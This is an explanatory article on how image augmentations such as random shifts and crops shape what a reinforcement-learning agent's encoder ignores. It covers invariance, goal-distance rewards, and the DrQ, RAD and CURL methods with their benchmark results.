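# Image augmentation as a choice of what a reinforcement learning agent's encoder ignores

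## Encoders, augmentations and what it means to treat two images as the same

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In visual reinforcement learning, the agent works from images, such as video game frames or the view from a camera above a robot arm. Learning from images is hard because a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, a common size in this research, contains 21,168 numbers, most of which are irrelevant to what the agent should do next. An agent with limited experience tends to rely on accidental features of the images it has seen, and then fails when the background or lighting changes.

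Image augmentation is a simple remedy borrowed from image classification. The researcher randomly shifts the stored images by a few pixels, crops them, recolours them or flips them, and trains the agent on the altered copies. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted it widely around 2020, and *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes random shifts as the most common kind.

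The altered copy usually keeps the original's action and reward. This treats whatever the alteration changed as irrelevant to the task. That is often correct, as when only the wallpaper behind a robot arm changes. If it is wrong, the agent learns to ignore something it needs.

### From the camera to an action

The state is how the world is: where the block lies, how fast the arm is swinging. The observation is the image that the agent receives of it. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the link between them as a function from states to observations, and note that the observation may be partial or noisy. A single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving, so researchers commonly join the last few frames, often three, into a frame stack and treat the stack as one observation. (Some papers call the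 stack itself the state.)

An image also contains things that are not part of the state. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, model an observation as a combination of the state and a list of "contexts", features such as floor colour and background style that vary without affecting the right decision. The agent sees only the combined image, with no labels to separate state from context.

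The encoder is the neural network that turns an observation into a short vector of perhaps fifty numbers. The space of these vectors is called latent space. The policy turns the vector into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The Q-function uses the same vector to assign each action a Q-value, which is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor. At a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps from now adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, to the Q-value.

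This arrangement makes the encoder a bottleneck. If two observations produce the same vector, the policy treats them identically and the Q-function gives them identical values, however different the two situations are. Later parts of the agent cannot recover a distinction that the encoder has dropped unless they have another source of information.

### Augmentation and invariance

Ma and colleagues write an augmentation as a function τ(o; ν) that takes an observation o and a random parameter ν and returns an altered observation. For a random shift, ν is the distance in pixels and the direction, and for a recolouring, it is the change in hue or brightness. Other augmentations blank out a patch of the image, add noise, or blend the observation with an unrelated photograph.

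An encoder f is exactly invariant to an augmentation if f(τ(o; ν)) = f(o) for every observation o and every permitted ν. *DeGuV* (2025), which presents a method for robot manipulation, uses a similar definition, in which a state and its visually perturbed counterpart share one latent vector. Echchahed and Castro define invariance for the Q-function, whose values must stay the same when the input changes, and for the policy, whose action probabilities must stay the same. If the encoder is invariant, the Q-function and policy computed from its output are too. The reverse does not hold, because a Q-function can map two different vectors to the same value. The encoder's output then still contains the difference, which can be used for something else.

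In practice, training makes an encoder approximately invariant, so it gives similar outputs for an image and its altered copies. Researchers sometimes just train the network on these copies and let it adapt, and sometimes add an explicit penalty. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) splits each encoding into a "content" part and a "style" part, and penalises the average squared distance between the content vectors of an image and its augmented copy. A small average is weaker than exact invariance because a few pairs may still be far apart.

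Such a penalty can reach zero if the encoder outputs the same vector for every image. Echchahed and Castro describe this failure, called collapse, as a constant risk of methods that only pull encodings together. One way Wang and colleagues guard against it is by comparing the encoder with a slowly updated copy of itself. They also add a loss for predicting the next content vector from the current one and the action, because an augmentation can only remove from the content vector what it varies. Their example is the agent's shadow, which is still there after recolouring and so might be encoded even though the agent has no use for it.

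Designers usually want an encoder to be invariant to more than one augmentation. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) extends the definition to a collection of augmentations: an encoder is invariant to the collection if it is invariant to each member. Such an encoder is also invariant to combinations of the members. If it gives the same output for an image and its mirror image, and for any image and its recoloured copy, it must also give the same output for the original and a recoloured mirror image, a pair the designer may never have considered.

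### Equivalence classes, and how they chain

An exactly invariant encoder therefore divides images into groups that do not overlap, and gives every image in a group the same vector. These groups are equivalence classes of the relation "has the same encoding as". It is an equivalence relation because every image matches itself, if A matches B then B matches A, and if A matches B and B matches C then A matches C. The encoder may merge more images than the augmentation requires, which leaves fewer distinct vectors.

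In *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) used this view to explain why strong augmentations help. They studied image classification, where a simple classifier is trained with labelled examples on an ideal encoder's output. Once the classifier has seen one example from a class of equivalent images, it classifies the rest of that class correctly. With K equivalence classes and n labelled examples, the worst-case expected error is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. Five examples leave an error of about 24% when there are four classes and about 3% when there are two. Because learning is faster with coarser classes, Dubois and colleagues suggest making augmentations as strong as possible while preserving the label. If a class contains images with different correct labels, more data can't fix the resulting errors.

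For an agent, the counterpart of "same label" is roughly "same value for every action". *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) proves that if states whose best achievable Q-values lie within some small ε of each other are merged, the best policy for the simplified problem is nearly optimal in the original one. The proof needs all the states in a group to be within ε of one another, not just each state and its neighbour. This matters because augmentation links neighbours.

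If an augmentation shifts images of a block on a blank background by up to 4 pixels either way, an image with the block at pixel 20 yields copies with the block anywhere from 16 to 24. A stored image with the block at 28 yields copies from 24 to 32. Both sets include the picture with the block at 24, so an exactly invariant encoder must give both originals the same vector. If the agent has also stored images with the block at 36, 44, 52 and 60, then even though no single shift exceeds 4 pixels, the encoder must give the same vector to images whose blocks are up to 40 pixels apart, nearly half the frame.

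The argument depends on the intermediate images. If the only stored images show the block at 20 and 60, their shifted copies never coincide, so invariance does not constrain the pair. A fixed landmark would also break the chain, because a shift moves the landmark along with the block, and the shifted image no longer matches an image of the block in a new place.

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, call this structure the augmentation graph. Each image is a point, and a line joins two images if some alteration of one equals some alteration of the other. Photographs of two different cars may be joined because both can be cropped to much the same tyre. The paper studies contrastive learning, which trains an encoder by pulling together the encodings of two altered copies of one image and pushing apart those of different images. Chaining helps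 in this setting because the overlaps bring the encodings of car photographs near each other without anyone labelling them as cars.

They also treat the case where the encodings of any two copies of the same image are at most ε apart. The gap can grow with every link, so their error bound includes the term Dε, where D measures how far the graph stretches. In the block example, six stored images connect pixel 20 to pixel 60, so the encodings of the two end positions can be at most 6ε apart, or 0.3 if ε is 0.05. An approximately invariant encoder may therefore keep some information about the block's position, but even a long chain leaves little room for it when ε is small.

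The same process does harm when it links images that should stay separate. *Chaos is a Ladder* (2022) reports an experiment with random crops of increasing strength on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy was 25% at a strength of 0.01, where the crops linked too few images, 75% at 0.92, and 29% at 1.96, where they linked images from different categories. These numbers do not carry over directly to agents. If anything, the chains should form more easily for an agent, because successive frames of a moving block differ by only a pixel or two and the agent's own experience includes the intermediate images.

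The reward usually prevents the chain from giving both images the same encoding. If the block on the left leads to a high return and the block on the right to a low one, training the Q-function to predict those returns forces the two encodings apart, and the encoder ends up with some compromise. This protection depends on the reward coming from outside the encoder.

An encoder can also treat different images as the same without any augmentation. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They constructed images with completely different visible content that produced the same 1,000 output numbers, exactly for one type of network and approximately for another. They blamed the ordinary training objective, which rewards a network for finding a few predictive features but does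 not reward it for registering the rest. They called this failure to respond to changes that matter "excessive invariance".

They define "matter" using a hypothetical oracle, such as a human judge. A change to an image is semantic if it changes the oracle's answer and a nuisance if it doesn't. Whether a change is a nuisance therefore depends on the question the oracle is answering and can't be determined from the image alone. For an agent, the question depends on the task, but in practice the designer has to answer it for the agent, so a nuisance variable is a feature that the designer declares irrelevant, rightly or not.

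### Distance to a goal as the reward

In many robot tasks nobody has a formula for the reward. What the designer has is a picture of the finished job. The simplest idea is to reward the agent for making its camera image resemble the picture, pixel by pixel, but this works badly, because two nearly identical arrangements of the world can differ enormously in their pixels. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, measured the distance in latent space instead. With e for the encoder, o for the current observation and g for the goal image, the reward is

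r = −‖e(o) − e(g)‖

that is, minus the distance between the two vectors. They tried a distance that weighted the latent dimensions differently and found that plain Euclidean distance did better. Their encoder learned by compressing images and rebuilding them, with no augmentation penalty, but the formula accepts any encoder.

This formula gives its maximum reward, zero, whenever e(o) = e(g), so the agent earns the maximum for every observation in the goal image's equivalence class. An observation can therefore differ from the goal in ways the encoder ignores and still count as success, and there is no longer an external reward to keep the two encodings apart.

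Suppose a block is either on the left or on the right, and either red or blue. An encoder represents it by two numbers. The first is −1 for left and 1 for right, and the second is −1 for red and 1 for blue. The goal image shows a red block on the left, so its encoding is (−1, −1). The reward is minus the distance between the encodings of the current state and the goal. The table gives this distance for each state, first with the original encoder and then with versions in which invariance makes one or both numbers constant.

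| State | Everything told apart | Colour ignored | Left and right merged | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, red (the goal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, blue | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Right, red | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, blue | 2.83 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Ignoring colour helps if the task is to move the block to the left and the block in the goal photograph only happened to be red. If the encoder tells every image apart, an agent with a blue block can never do better than −2, because it cannot repaint the block, and moving the block from right to left gains it only 0.83. If the encoder ignores colour, the same move gains the full 2.

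Now suppose a tray holds one block of each colour and the job is to put the red one on the left. With the same encoder and augmentation, the agent gets the maximum reward even if it puts the blue one there.

Merging left and right, as a mirror flip would, is wrong for both. A red block earns the maximum reward wherever it is, so the agent has no reason to move it. With both numbers gone, the reward is zero in every state, so every action has the same Q-value and the agent has nothing to learn. The training log would still show the highest possible reward from the first step.

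Approximate invariance has a weaker version of the same effect. If training shrinks the position number to −0.1 and 0.1 and leaves colour alone, a red block on the right is 0.2 from the goal and a blue block on the left is 2 away. The goal still scores best, but the reward for moving the block is ten times smaller, and a little noise in the encodings could outweigh it. If the designer also treats anything within 0.25 of the goal as a success, a red block on the right counts as one.

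The question to put to any augmentation, then, is which differences the designer declares irrelevant by choosing it, and whether that declaration is true of the task at hand. The declared differences include those that arise through combinations and chains. As for truth, Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, proposed a formal test, that the alteration should leave the value of every action unchanged. It fails in simple cases: *rQdia* (2025) gives the example of an agent that earns reward for moving right, for which a rotated image may no longer match the recorded reward. (Sometimes the designer can repair the mismatch by changing the action along with the image, a property called equivariance.)

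Applying the test takes knowledge of the task that isn't in the images, and careful people can disagree about the result. Both surveys use driving as an example. Ma and colleagues list the number of people walking at the roadside as task-irrelevant, along with the style of the buildings. Echchahed and Castro list pedestrian movements among the things a driving agent must represent. The two lists can be reconciled, since most people on a pavement stay there, but an encoder trained to ignore everyone at the roadside would also miss a person about to step into the road.

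## Random shifts in DrQ and RAD

Two papers from April 2020 made random shifts the standard augmentation for agents that learn from images. Kostrikov and colleagues introduced DrQ ("data-regularized Q"), and *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAD.

Both groups worked mainly with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a critic and an actor. The critic is a Q-function, and the actor is a policy that learns to choose actions the critic values highly. SAC saves every step in a replay buffer and trains both parts on random samples from it. It performs well when given a simulated robot's joint positions and velocities, but badly when given images.

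Kostrikov and colleagues trained SAC on three simulated robot tasks with five encoders, which had between 220,000 and 2.4 million parameters. The larger the encoder, the worse the agent did. This is a typical sign of overfitting, in which a network fits the images it was trained on but learns little that carries over to new ones. When they added random shifts, all five encoders did about equally well.

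### The training step

DrQ takes an 84×84 frame, adds four pixels on every side by repeating the edge pixels, and cuts a random 84×84 window out of the resulting 92×92 image. The window has nine possible positions across and nine down, so there are 81 possible copies, including the original. DrQ makes a new random copy every time it takes an observation from the replay buffer. When the agent acts, it receives the unaltered image.

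Laskin and colleagues emphasize that all the frames in a stack have to shift together. If each frame shifted independently by up to 4 pixels in either direction, a ball that had moved 2 pixels to the right could appear to have moved anywhere from 6 pixels left to 10 pixels right, and the agent could no longer tell its speed.

SAC trains the critic towards a target, which is the reward the agent received plus the discounted value that the critic currently gives to the next observation. DrQ computes that value on K shifted copies of the next observation and averages the results. Leaving out a term by which SAC encourages varied actions, the target is

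y = r + γ · (1/K) · Σ Q(f(s′, νₖ), aₖ)

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next observation, f(s′, νₖ) is its k-th shifted copy and aₖ is the action the policy chooses there. DrQ then takes M shifted copies of the current observation, measures how far the critic's value for each one is from y, and minimises the average squared difference. On the robot tasks, K and M are both 2.

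Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the critic assigns values of 50 and 54 to two randomly shifted copies of the next observation. The target averages these values, giving 1 + 0.99 × 52 = 52.48. If the critic assigns 49 and 55 to two shifted copies of the current observation, training pulls both values towards 52.48. They become similar because they share a target, although the loss has no term for the difference between them.

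With K = M = 1, DrQ becomes RAD, apart from the choice of augmentation and some settings. *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Jiang and Weng, 2024) shows that averaging over more copies makes both the target and the loss less noisy, which should steady training. Averaging doesn't seem to be essential, though, because the later DrQ-v2 dropped the averaged target.

The loss also covers only the action the agent took, since the buffer holds no reward for the others. *rQdia* adds a penalty that pushes the critic to give an image and its shifted copy the same values across many actions. The preprint reports that this improved DrQ on 9 of 12 robot tasks, but it still contains placeholder captions, so I would not rely on its scores.

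### What the condition demands

Kostrikov and colleagues call an alteration f an optimality-invariant transformation if

Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a) for every s, a and ν

where s is the frame stack, a is the action and ν is the size and direction of the shift. If this holds, the stored reward and target are as correct for a shifted copy as for the original, and each stored step supplies 81 valid training examples.

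They also warned against borrowing augmentations from image recognition without thought. A mirrored photograph of a cat should still be labelled "cat", but in many control tasks the same kind of alteration would change the reward. They gave random shifts as an example that meets the condition, but did not test whether it does. Instead, they compared scores on the robot tasks using shifts, blanked-out patches, flips, small rotations and brightness changes, and shifts did best.

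Taken literally, the condition fails for shifts in almost any task. As Hu and colleagues note, if the condition holds for each permitted alteration, it also holds for any combination of them, as exact invariance does. Shifting a picture 4 pixels right and 4 pixels down 21 times moves the whole original out of the 84-pixel frame (21 × 4 = 84), and the repeated edge pixels fill the frame with the colour of the top left corner. The condition would then require every action to be worth as much in this blank picture as in the original.

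What DrQ needs in practice is weaker: a single shift of an observation that the agent has really met should barely change the values.

### The cost of merging states with different values

Suppose an exactly invariant critic merges two observations in which an action has true values q₁ and q₂. It must assign the action the same value x in both. Since |x − q₁| + |x − q₂| ≥ |q₁ − q₂|, at least one of the two errors is |q₁ − q₂|/2 or more. Setting x to the midpoint minimizes the larger error, and both errors are then exactly |q₁ − q₂|/2.

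For example, a gripper holds a block over a plain table and must drop it at pixel 42 or further right in the camera image. Nothing on the table marks the line. A drop ends the attempt and earns 10 on the correct side and 0 on the wrong side. The gripper can also carry the block 4 pixels to the right. With the block at pixel 40, the best plan is to carry it once and then drop it, which is worth 9 at a discount factor of 0.9. With the block at pixel 44, it is best to drop it immediately, which is worth 10.

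A shift of 4 pixels turns the first image into the second, so an exactly invariant critic gives both the same values. If half the drops in the buffer landed on the correct side, the critic values a drop at 5, which is wrong by 5 in both places. Carrying the block leads to another image that the critic values the same way, so carrying is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The agent therefore drops the block at once in either place. If it starts equally often at 40 and 44, it earns 5 on average, compared with 9.5 for an agent that can tell the two apart. If 80% of the stored drops were on the correct side, the critic would value a drop at 8, which is wrong by 2 on the correct side and by 8 on the other.

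DrQ doesn't enforce exact invariance, and its shifts do less harm than exact invariance would. An image with the block at 40 could be a shifted copy of an original with the block anywhere from 36 to 44. If the stored positions are evenly spread, a critic that minimises squared error learns the average value over those nine positions. Three of them are in the drop zone, so the critic learns a value of 3.3 for dropping the block at 40, where the true value is 0. At 44 it learns 7.8, where the true value is 10. At 30 and 50 it learns the correct values. Training on shifted copies therefore blurs the values near the edge of the drop zone and leaves the rest unchanged. An agent with these values would probably carry the block a few pixels too far before letting go, which does little harm.

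That is probably why small shifts are safe in so many tasks. The value of an action seldom changes sharply within 4 pixels, and where it does, the agent can often do well enough by acting a little cautiously near that change. Performance would suffer more on a task that needs single-pixel accuracy relative to the frame.

### What a shift merges

If the line is painted on the table, a shift moves it along with the block. A block 2 pixels short of the line therefore stays 2 pixels short in every copy, and the critic can learn the correct value on each side of the line.

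Random shifts remove information about where objects are in the frame but keep their positions relative to each other. Many tasks need only relative positions, because the scene contains a landmark such as the robot's base, the edge of a table or a target. Shifts are risky when the goal is defined by its position in a fixed camera's view and nothing visible marks it.

Shifts can also remove or distort objects at the border. If an object 3 pixels wide touches the left edge of the frame, shifting the image left by 3 or 4 pixels removes it, which happens in two of the nine horizontal positions, or 22% of copies. Shifting the image right by 4 pixels stretches the object to 7 pixels wide, because the edge pixels are repeated to fill the gap. An agent that has to react to something just entering the frame therefore trains on many copies in which it is missing, with the target unchanged.

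How much this matters depends on how the camera frames the scene. In *Learning Better with Less* (2023), Ma, Zhang and colleagues argue that the loss is mild in the DeepMind Control Suite, the set of simulated robot tasks that both DrQ and RAD used, because the robot is always in the centre of the image. They expected more harm in realistic scenes, and designed an alternative that adds a random number of pixels to each side and then shrinks the image back to its original size, so that nothing leaves the frame.

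They compared the two in CARLA, a driving simulator, averaging scores over four kinds of weather. After 100,000 steps, the agent scored 56.7 without augmentation, 99.7 with ordinary shifts and 110.8 with the version that keeps the border. After 200,000 steps, the scores were 92.5, 217.8 and 227.7. Ordinary shifts roughly doubled the score, and keeping the border raised it by another 5% to 11%. The smaller gain is uncertain because each setting had five runs and their scores varied considerably.

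### RAD's experiments

Laskin and colleagues compared ten augmentations, and random crop, which cuts an 84×84 window out of a 100×100 image, performed best in their tests. A crop both moves the contents of the image and hides a strip around the edge. To separate these effects, they invented two further augmentations. "Translate" places the full image at a random position inside a larger black frame, so the contents move but stay fully visible. "Window" blacks out the strip that a crop would have removed, without moving the rest.

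The gains came from translation, and hiding the edge of the image had little effect. On two tasks, even placing the 100×100 image at random inside a 102×102 frame, which moves it by at most 2 pixels, was much better than no augmentation.

The RAD paper also tested combinations of augmentations on Walker Walk, a task in which a two-legged robot learns to walk. It used this task because SAC fails there without augmentation, scoring well below 200 out of a possible 1,000. It applied every ordered pair of six augmentations in sequence and compared the scores after 500,000 steps with those from single augmentations. Most augmentations improved on plain SAC. Random crop alone was the best by a large margin, and adding a second augmentation to it lowered the score. Ma and colleagues later found much the same with other augmentations and other ways of mixing them.

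The table shows average scores on six control tasks after 500,000 steps, over ten runs each. The DrQ column comes from Kostrikov and colleagues and the others from Laskin and colleagues. The last column shows scores for SAC with direct access to the robot's joint positions and velocities, a rough upper bound.

| Task | SAC from images | RAD | DrQ | SAC from joint data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger Spin | 192 | 947 | 938 | 923 |
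| Cartpole Swingup | 419 | 863 | 868 | 848 |
| Reacher Easy | 145 | 955 | 942 | 923 |
| Cheetah Run | 197 | 728 | 660 | 795 |
| Walker Walk | 42 | 918 | 921 | 948 |
| Ball in Cup Catch | 312 | 974 | 963 | 974 |

Augmentation roughly quadrupled the average score and closed most of the gap to the agent with joint data. After only 100,000 steps, the gap was still wide on Walker Walk, where RAD scored 504 and the agent with joint data scored 891. RAD and DrQ scored similarly throughout, which suggests DrQ's extra averaging matters little by this point, although the two groups used different settings. In Kostrikov and colleagues' tests, larger K and M did help, mainly on harder tasks such as Cheetah Run.

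These scores come from the environment the agent trained in. Laskin and colleagues also tested agents on unseen levels of procedurally generated video games, where the best augmentation varied from game to game.

### Two Atari games that got worse

Kostrikov and colleagues also tested DrQ on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps of experience in each. Here they set K = M = 1 and combined the shifts with random brightness changes, which multiply the whole image by a number close to 1. They scaled each game's score so that random play is 0 and a human player is 1. The median over the games rose from 0.058 without augmentation to 0.268 with it.

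Two earlier agents without this kind of augmentation had scored only 0.161 and 0.204, and a competing method, CURL, had scored 0.248. Still, scores improved in 24 of the 26 games.

The two exceptions were Assault, which fell from 589.5 to 452.4, and Private Eye, which fell from 351.3 to −13.6. Assault's human-normalized score fell from 0.71 to 0.44. The Private Eye drop matters less, because a human scores about 69,600 there and even 351.3 is only 0.5% of the way from random play to human play. The other agents in the comparison scored between 58 and 105, so the 351.3 may have been luck.

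The experiment can't show whether the worse result in Assault came from the shifts erasing useful information about frame position, from the brightness changes, or from chance, since each figure is an average over five runs and the table gives no spread. Separating the effects of the shifts and the brightness changes would take runs with each alone.

Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control*, added the same two augmentations to a different Atari agent, which predicts a whole distribution of future rewards, whereas DrQ's agent predicts an average. Its performance dropped sharply, making it the worst of all the agents they compared. Whether a shift preserves the true values depends on the game, and the games were almost the same, so the opposite results must be partly due to how each agent learns.

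### Invariance or regularisation?

One explanation for why shifts help is that position in the frame doesn't matter, and teaching the encoder this reduces the experience the agent needs. The other is that shifts act as regularisation. They keep a large network from fitting accidental details of its small set of images, and other mild disturbances could have the same effect. If regularisation is the main cause, a high score is weak evidence that the agent was right to ignore frame position.

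Some of the evidence fits both explanations. Shifts restored the large encoders' performance in Kostrikov and colleagues' first experiment, but a true invariance could also do this by reducing overfitting. Both explanations also fit another of their tests, in which they trained four times as often on the same experience. Without augmentation, this worsened overfitting on some tasks, and with shifts it sped up learning.

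The 2-pixel result is harder to explain by invariance, because so small a shift teaches the encoder very little about position. Laskin and colleagues' map of where the encoder was most active is also harder to explain this way. In the Cheetah task, the encoder trained without augmentation responded to the stars in the background, while the one trained with random crops responded mostly to the robot's body. A shift moves the stars and the robot together, so invariance to shifts gives an encoder no reason to ignore the stars.

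*Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) proposes an explanation for why shifts help. The critic learns from targets that contain its own predictions, and early in training, when rewards are small and rare, those predictions make up nearly all of the target. A flexible encoder with no regularisation can fit them very closely by becoming extremely sensitive to small details of the images. The critic's values then become wrong and vary wildly, which the paper calls "catastrophic self-overfitting". Shifts interfere with this because a feature tuned to exact pixels no longer matches when the image moves. Without augmentation, SAC's scores on Walker Walk fell from 127 after 100,000 steps to 42 after 500,000, which is consistent with this explanation.

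If this is right, preventing the instability in some other way should work about as well. A-LIX does so by regularising the encoder's gradients, the signals that adjust its parameters during training. Ma and colleagues list average scores across 12 control tasks: 586 for A-LIX, 548 for DrQ-v2 with its random shifts and 52 for plain SAC. Much of the benefit therefore seems available without training the encoder on shifted images, though scores vary widely between runs.

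A network that trains for long on changing targets can lose its plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that augmentation mainly helps the critic recover plasticity early in training, and that a critic that doesn't recover in time never does. This explanation also concerns the state of the network and doesn't require frame position to be irrelevant.

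Ma and colleagues measured an augmentation's "hardness" by training an agent without it, then dividing the agent's score on normal images by its score on augmented ones. When agents trained with augmentation, their performance dropped steeply as hardness rose. At a fixed hardness, augmentations that could move the image to more positions did better. Random shifts have low hardness and many possible positions, which would explain their success without assuming anything about the task.

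Tomar and colleagues have a third explanation for crops, which applies when the background is distracting. They put moving video behind the robot and noted that a crop removes only background, because the robot is always in the centre. The score for crops fell from 0.34 to 0.30 when they moved the robot off-centre, and to 0.23 when they zoomed out. They call this a drastic drop, but the uncertainties are 0.08 to 0.14, so the ranges overlap. Their idea also can't explain the gains on plain backgrounds, where Laskin and colleagues found that hiding the edge did almost nothing.

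When an agent trains and acts in the same environment, random shifts probably help mostly through regularisation. The driving results support this, since ordinary shifts doubled the score even though they discard information at the border. Shifts can be worth using even when the exact position of objects matters somewhat to the task, because the instability they prevent would do more harm than the blurring of values they cause.

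### Shifts in current agents

Researchers still use random shifts, often alongside a stronger augmentation. *Dream to Generalize* (2025) trains an agent that learns a predictive model of its environment. It uses random shifts as its "soft" augmentation, while its "hard" augmentation blends the observation with an unrelated photograph.

*How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026) applies random shifts to vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The researchers fine-tuned two such models by reinforcement learning, shifting the critic's images by up to 10 pixels and training the policy on unaltered images. Under conditions that differed from training, shifts raised the average success rate from 73.9% to 78.9% on one model and from 66.0% to 76.0% on the other. Blending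 in other images did better than shifts on the first model, at 81.7%, but worse on the second. Combining shifts and blending did worse than shifts alone on both models.

This experiment also gives the invariance explanation some support. Each augmentation helped most with the changes in test conditions that it resembled, and a general stabilizing effect on the critic would not obviously produce that pattern.

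## Random crops in the contrastive loss of CURL

DrQ and RAD train the critic on shifted or cropped images and leave the encoder to adapt. Two copies of one observation end up with similar values because they share a target, but their encodings can still differ. Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, added a second loss that acts on the encoder directly. It trains the encoder so that the vectors of two random crops of one observation match each other better than they match the vectors of other observations. (CURL stands for Contrastive Unsupervised Representations for Reinforcement Learning.)

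This loss does not use the reward, so the encoder can learn from it before the agent has received any. But the loss also provides no signal when a crop removes something the task needs. In CURL, the critic's loss can still provide that signal, because both losses train the same encoder.

### The matching problem

On the robot tasks, CURL draws 512 observations at a time from the replay buffer and crops each one twice at random. The first crop is the query, also called the anchor. The second crop is its positive key, and the second crops of the other 511 observations are the negatives. The loss trains the encoder to produce vectors that make each query more similar to its positive key than to the negatives.

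CURL uses two encoders with the same architecture. The query encoder is the one that the policy and the critic use. The key encoder is a slow-moving average of it. After each update, with θq and θk for the two sets of parameters, CURL sets

θk ← m·θk + (1 − m)·θq

On the robot tasks m is 0.95, so the key encoder moves 5% of the way towards the query encoder with each update. Training doesn't adjust it in any other way. This gives the query encoder steadier keys to match than if training adjusted both encoders directly.

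The score for a query vector q and a key vector k is qᵀWk, where W is a matrix that CURL learns along with the encoder. If W were the identity matrix, this would be the ordinary dot product. A learned W can give some components more weight than others, and some no weight at all. With two components and a W that uses only the first, the pair (1, 5) and (1, −5) gets the same score as the pair (1, 5) and (1, 5). Two crops can therefore score highly even if their encodings are far apart. The encoder could keep information about frame position in components that W gives no weight, and the critic could still use it.

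The loss, called InfoNCE, turns the scores into probabilities. With k₊ for the positive key and kᵢ for the negatives, it is

L = −log [ exp(qᵀWk₊) / (exp(qᵀWk₊) + Σ exp(qᵀWkᵢ)) ]

The fraction is the probability of the correct key, computed from the scores. The equation in the CURL paper omits the minus sign, so minimising it as printed would push matching crops apart. The paper's code uses the standard cross-entropy function, which includes the sign, and Sun, Qian and Miao (2022) print the loss with it in *CCLF*.

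If a query's positive key scores 2 and its two negatives score 0 and 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. The positive key gets a probability of 7.39/11.11 = 0.665, and the loss is −log 0.665, or about 0.41. If all three keys had the same score, the loss would be log 3, or 1.10. The loss approaches zero as the positive key's score increases relative to the negatives' scores.

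Training lowers each negative's score with a strength equal to that negative's share of the probability. Here the strength is 0.09 for the negative that scored 0 and 0.24 for the one that scored 1, so it is greatest for the negative that most resembles the query.

### Two limits on the crop

Srinivas and colleagues took random cropping from image recognition, but restricted it in two ways to protect information that an agent needs.

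The first restriction is on the size of the crop. CURL cuts an 84×84 window out of a 100×100 image, which keeps 84% of each side and 71% of the area. Srinivas and colleagues contrast this with image recognition, where the ratio can be as low as 0.08. They don't say whether 0.08 refers to the side or the area, but either way such a crop discards most of the picture. What remains may be enough to recognise a cat, for example from an ear. But an agent's encoder would often have to match a crop that contains the block with one that doesn't, which would teach it that the block's presence is irrelevant.

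CURL's crops can still remove objects near the border. The published code starts the window 0 to 15 pixels from the left and top edges, so two crops of one frame can be offset by up to 15 pixels horizontally and vertically. Two of DrQ's shifted copies can be offset by at most 8. An object within the leftmost 15 columns of the frame may be whole in one CURL crop and missing from the other.

The second restriction is that every frame in a stack gets the same crop, as in RAD. RAD argues that separate shifts would hide an object's speed. Separate crops would be worse in a contrastive loss, because the query and its positive key would usually show the same object moving at different speeds, and the loss would reward the encoder for ignoring motion.

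Srinivas and colleagues tested whether the encoder learns anything from motion by building a variant whose contrastive loss uses only the first frame of each stack. The full version did better in most environments. The exceptions were Reacher and Ball in Cup, where they think a still image is enough to solve the task, unlike in Walker and Cheetah, which need balance and coordination. The variant also encodes the three frames separately before joining them, so some of the performance gap may come from that change of architecture.

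### What the contrastive loss adds to cropping

The table compares CURL's average scores over ten runs with those of SAC with joint data. All the figures come from Srinivas and colleagues.

| Task | CURL, 100,000 steps | Joint data, 100,000 steps | CURL, 500,000 steps | Joint data, 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger Spin | 767 | 811 | 926 | 923 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 582 | 835 | 841 | 848 |
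| Reacher Easy | 538 | 746 | 929 | 923 |
| Cheetah Run | 299 | 616 | 518 | 795 |
| Walker Walk | 403 | 891 | 902 | 948 |
| Ball in Cup Catch | 769 | 746 | 959 | 974 |

After 500,000 steps, CURL came within 50 points of the agent with joint data on every task except Cheetah Run. This was a large advance at the time. After 100,000 steps, CURL's median score was 1.9 times that of Dreamer, a strong method that learns a model of its environment.

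RAD soon did better with the crops alone, without the contrastive loss. Its scores after 500,000 steps were higher than CURL's on all six tasks, by 15 to 26 points on five of them and by 210 on Cheetah Run (728 against 518). The two papers may differ in other settings, but these results do not show that the contrastive loss improves on training the critic with cropped images. Srinivas and colleagues concede that RAD and DrQ are likely to work better when the environment supplies plenty of reward, because those methods optimise the reward directly.

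Two further experiments in CURL isolate the effect of the contrastive loss. In one, the contrastive loss used crops but SAC trained on the original images. This doubled plain SAC's scores on average, and most tasks improved again when SAC also received crops. In the other, the critic's gradients were kept from reaching the encoder's image-processing layers, so only the contrastive loss trained them. The agent still learned nearly optimal behaviour in most environments, with Cheetah the main exception. So for these simple scenes, an encoder trained to match crops keeps most of the information the tasks need.

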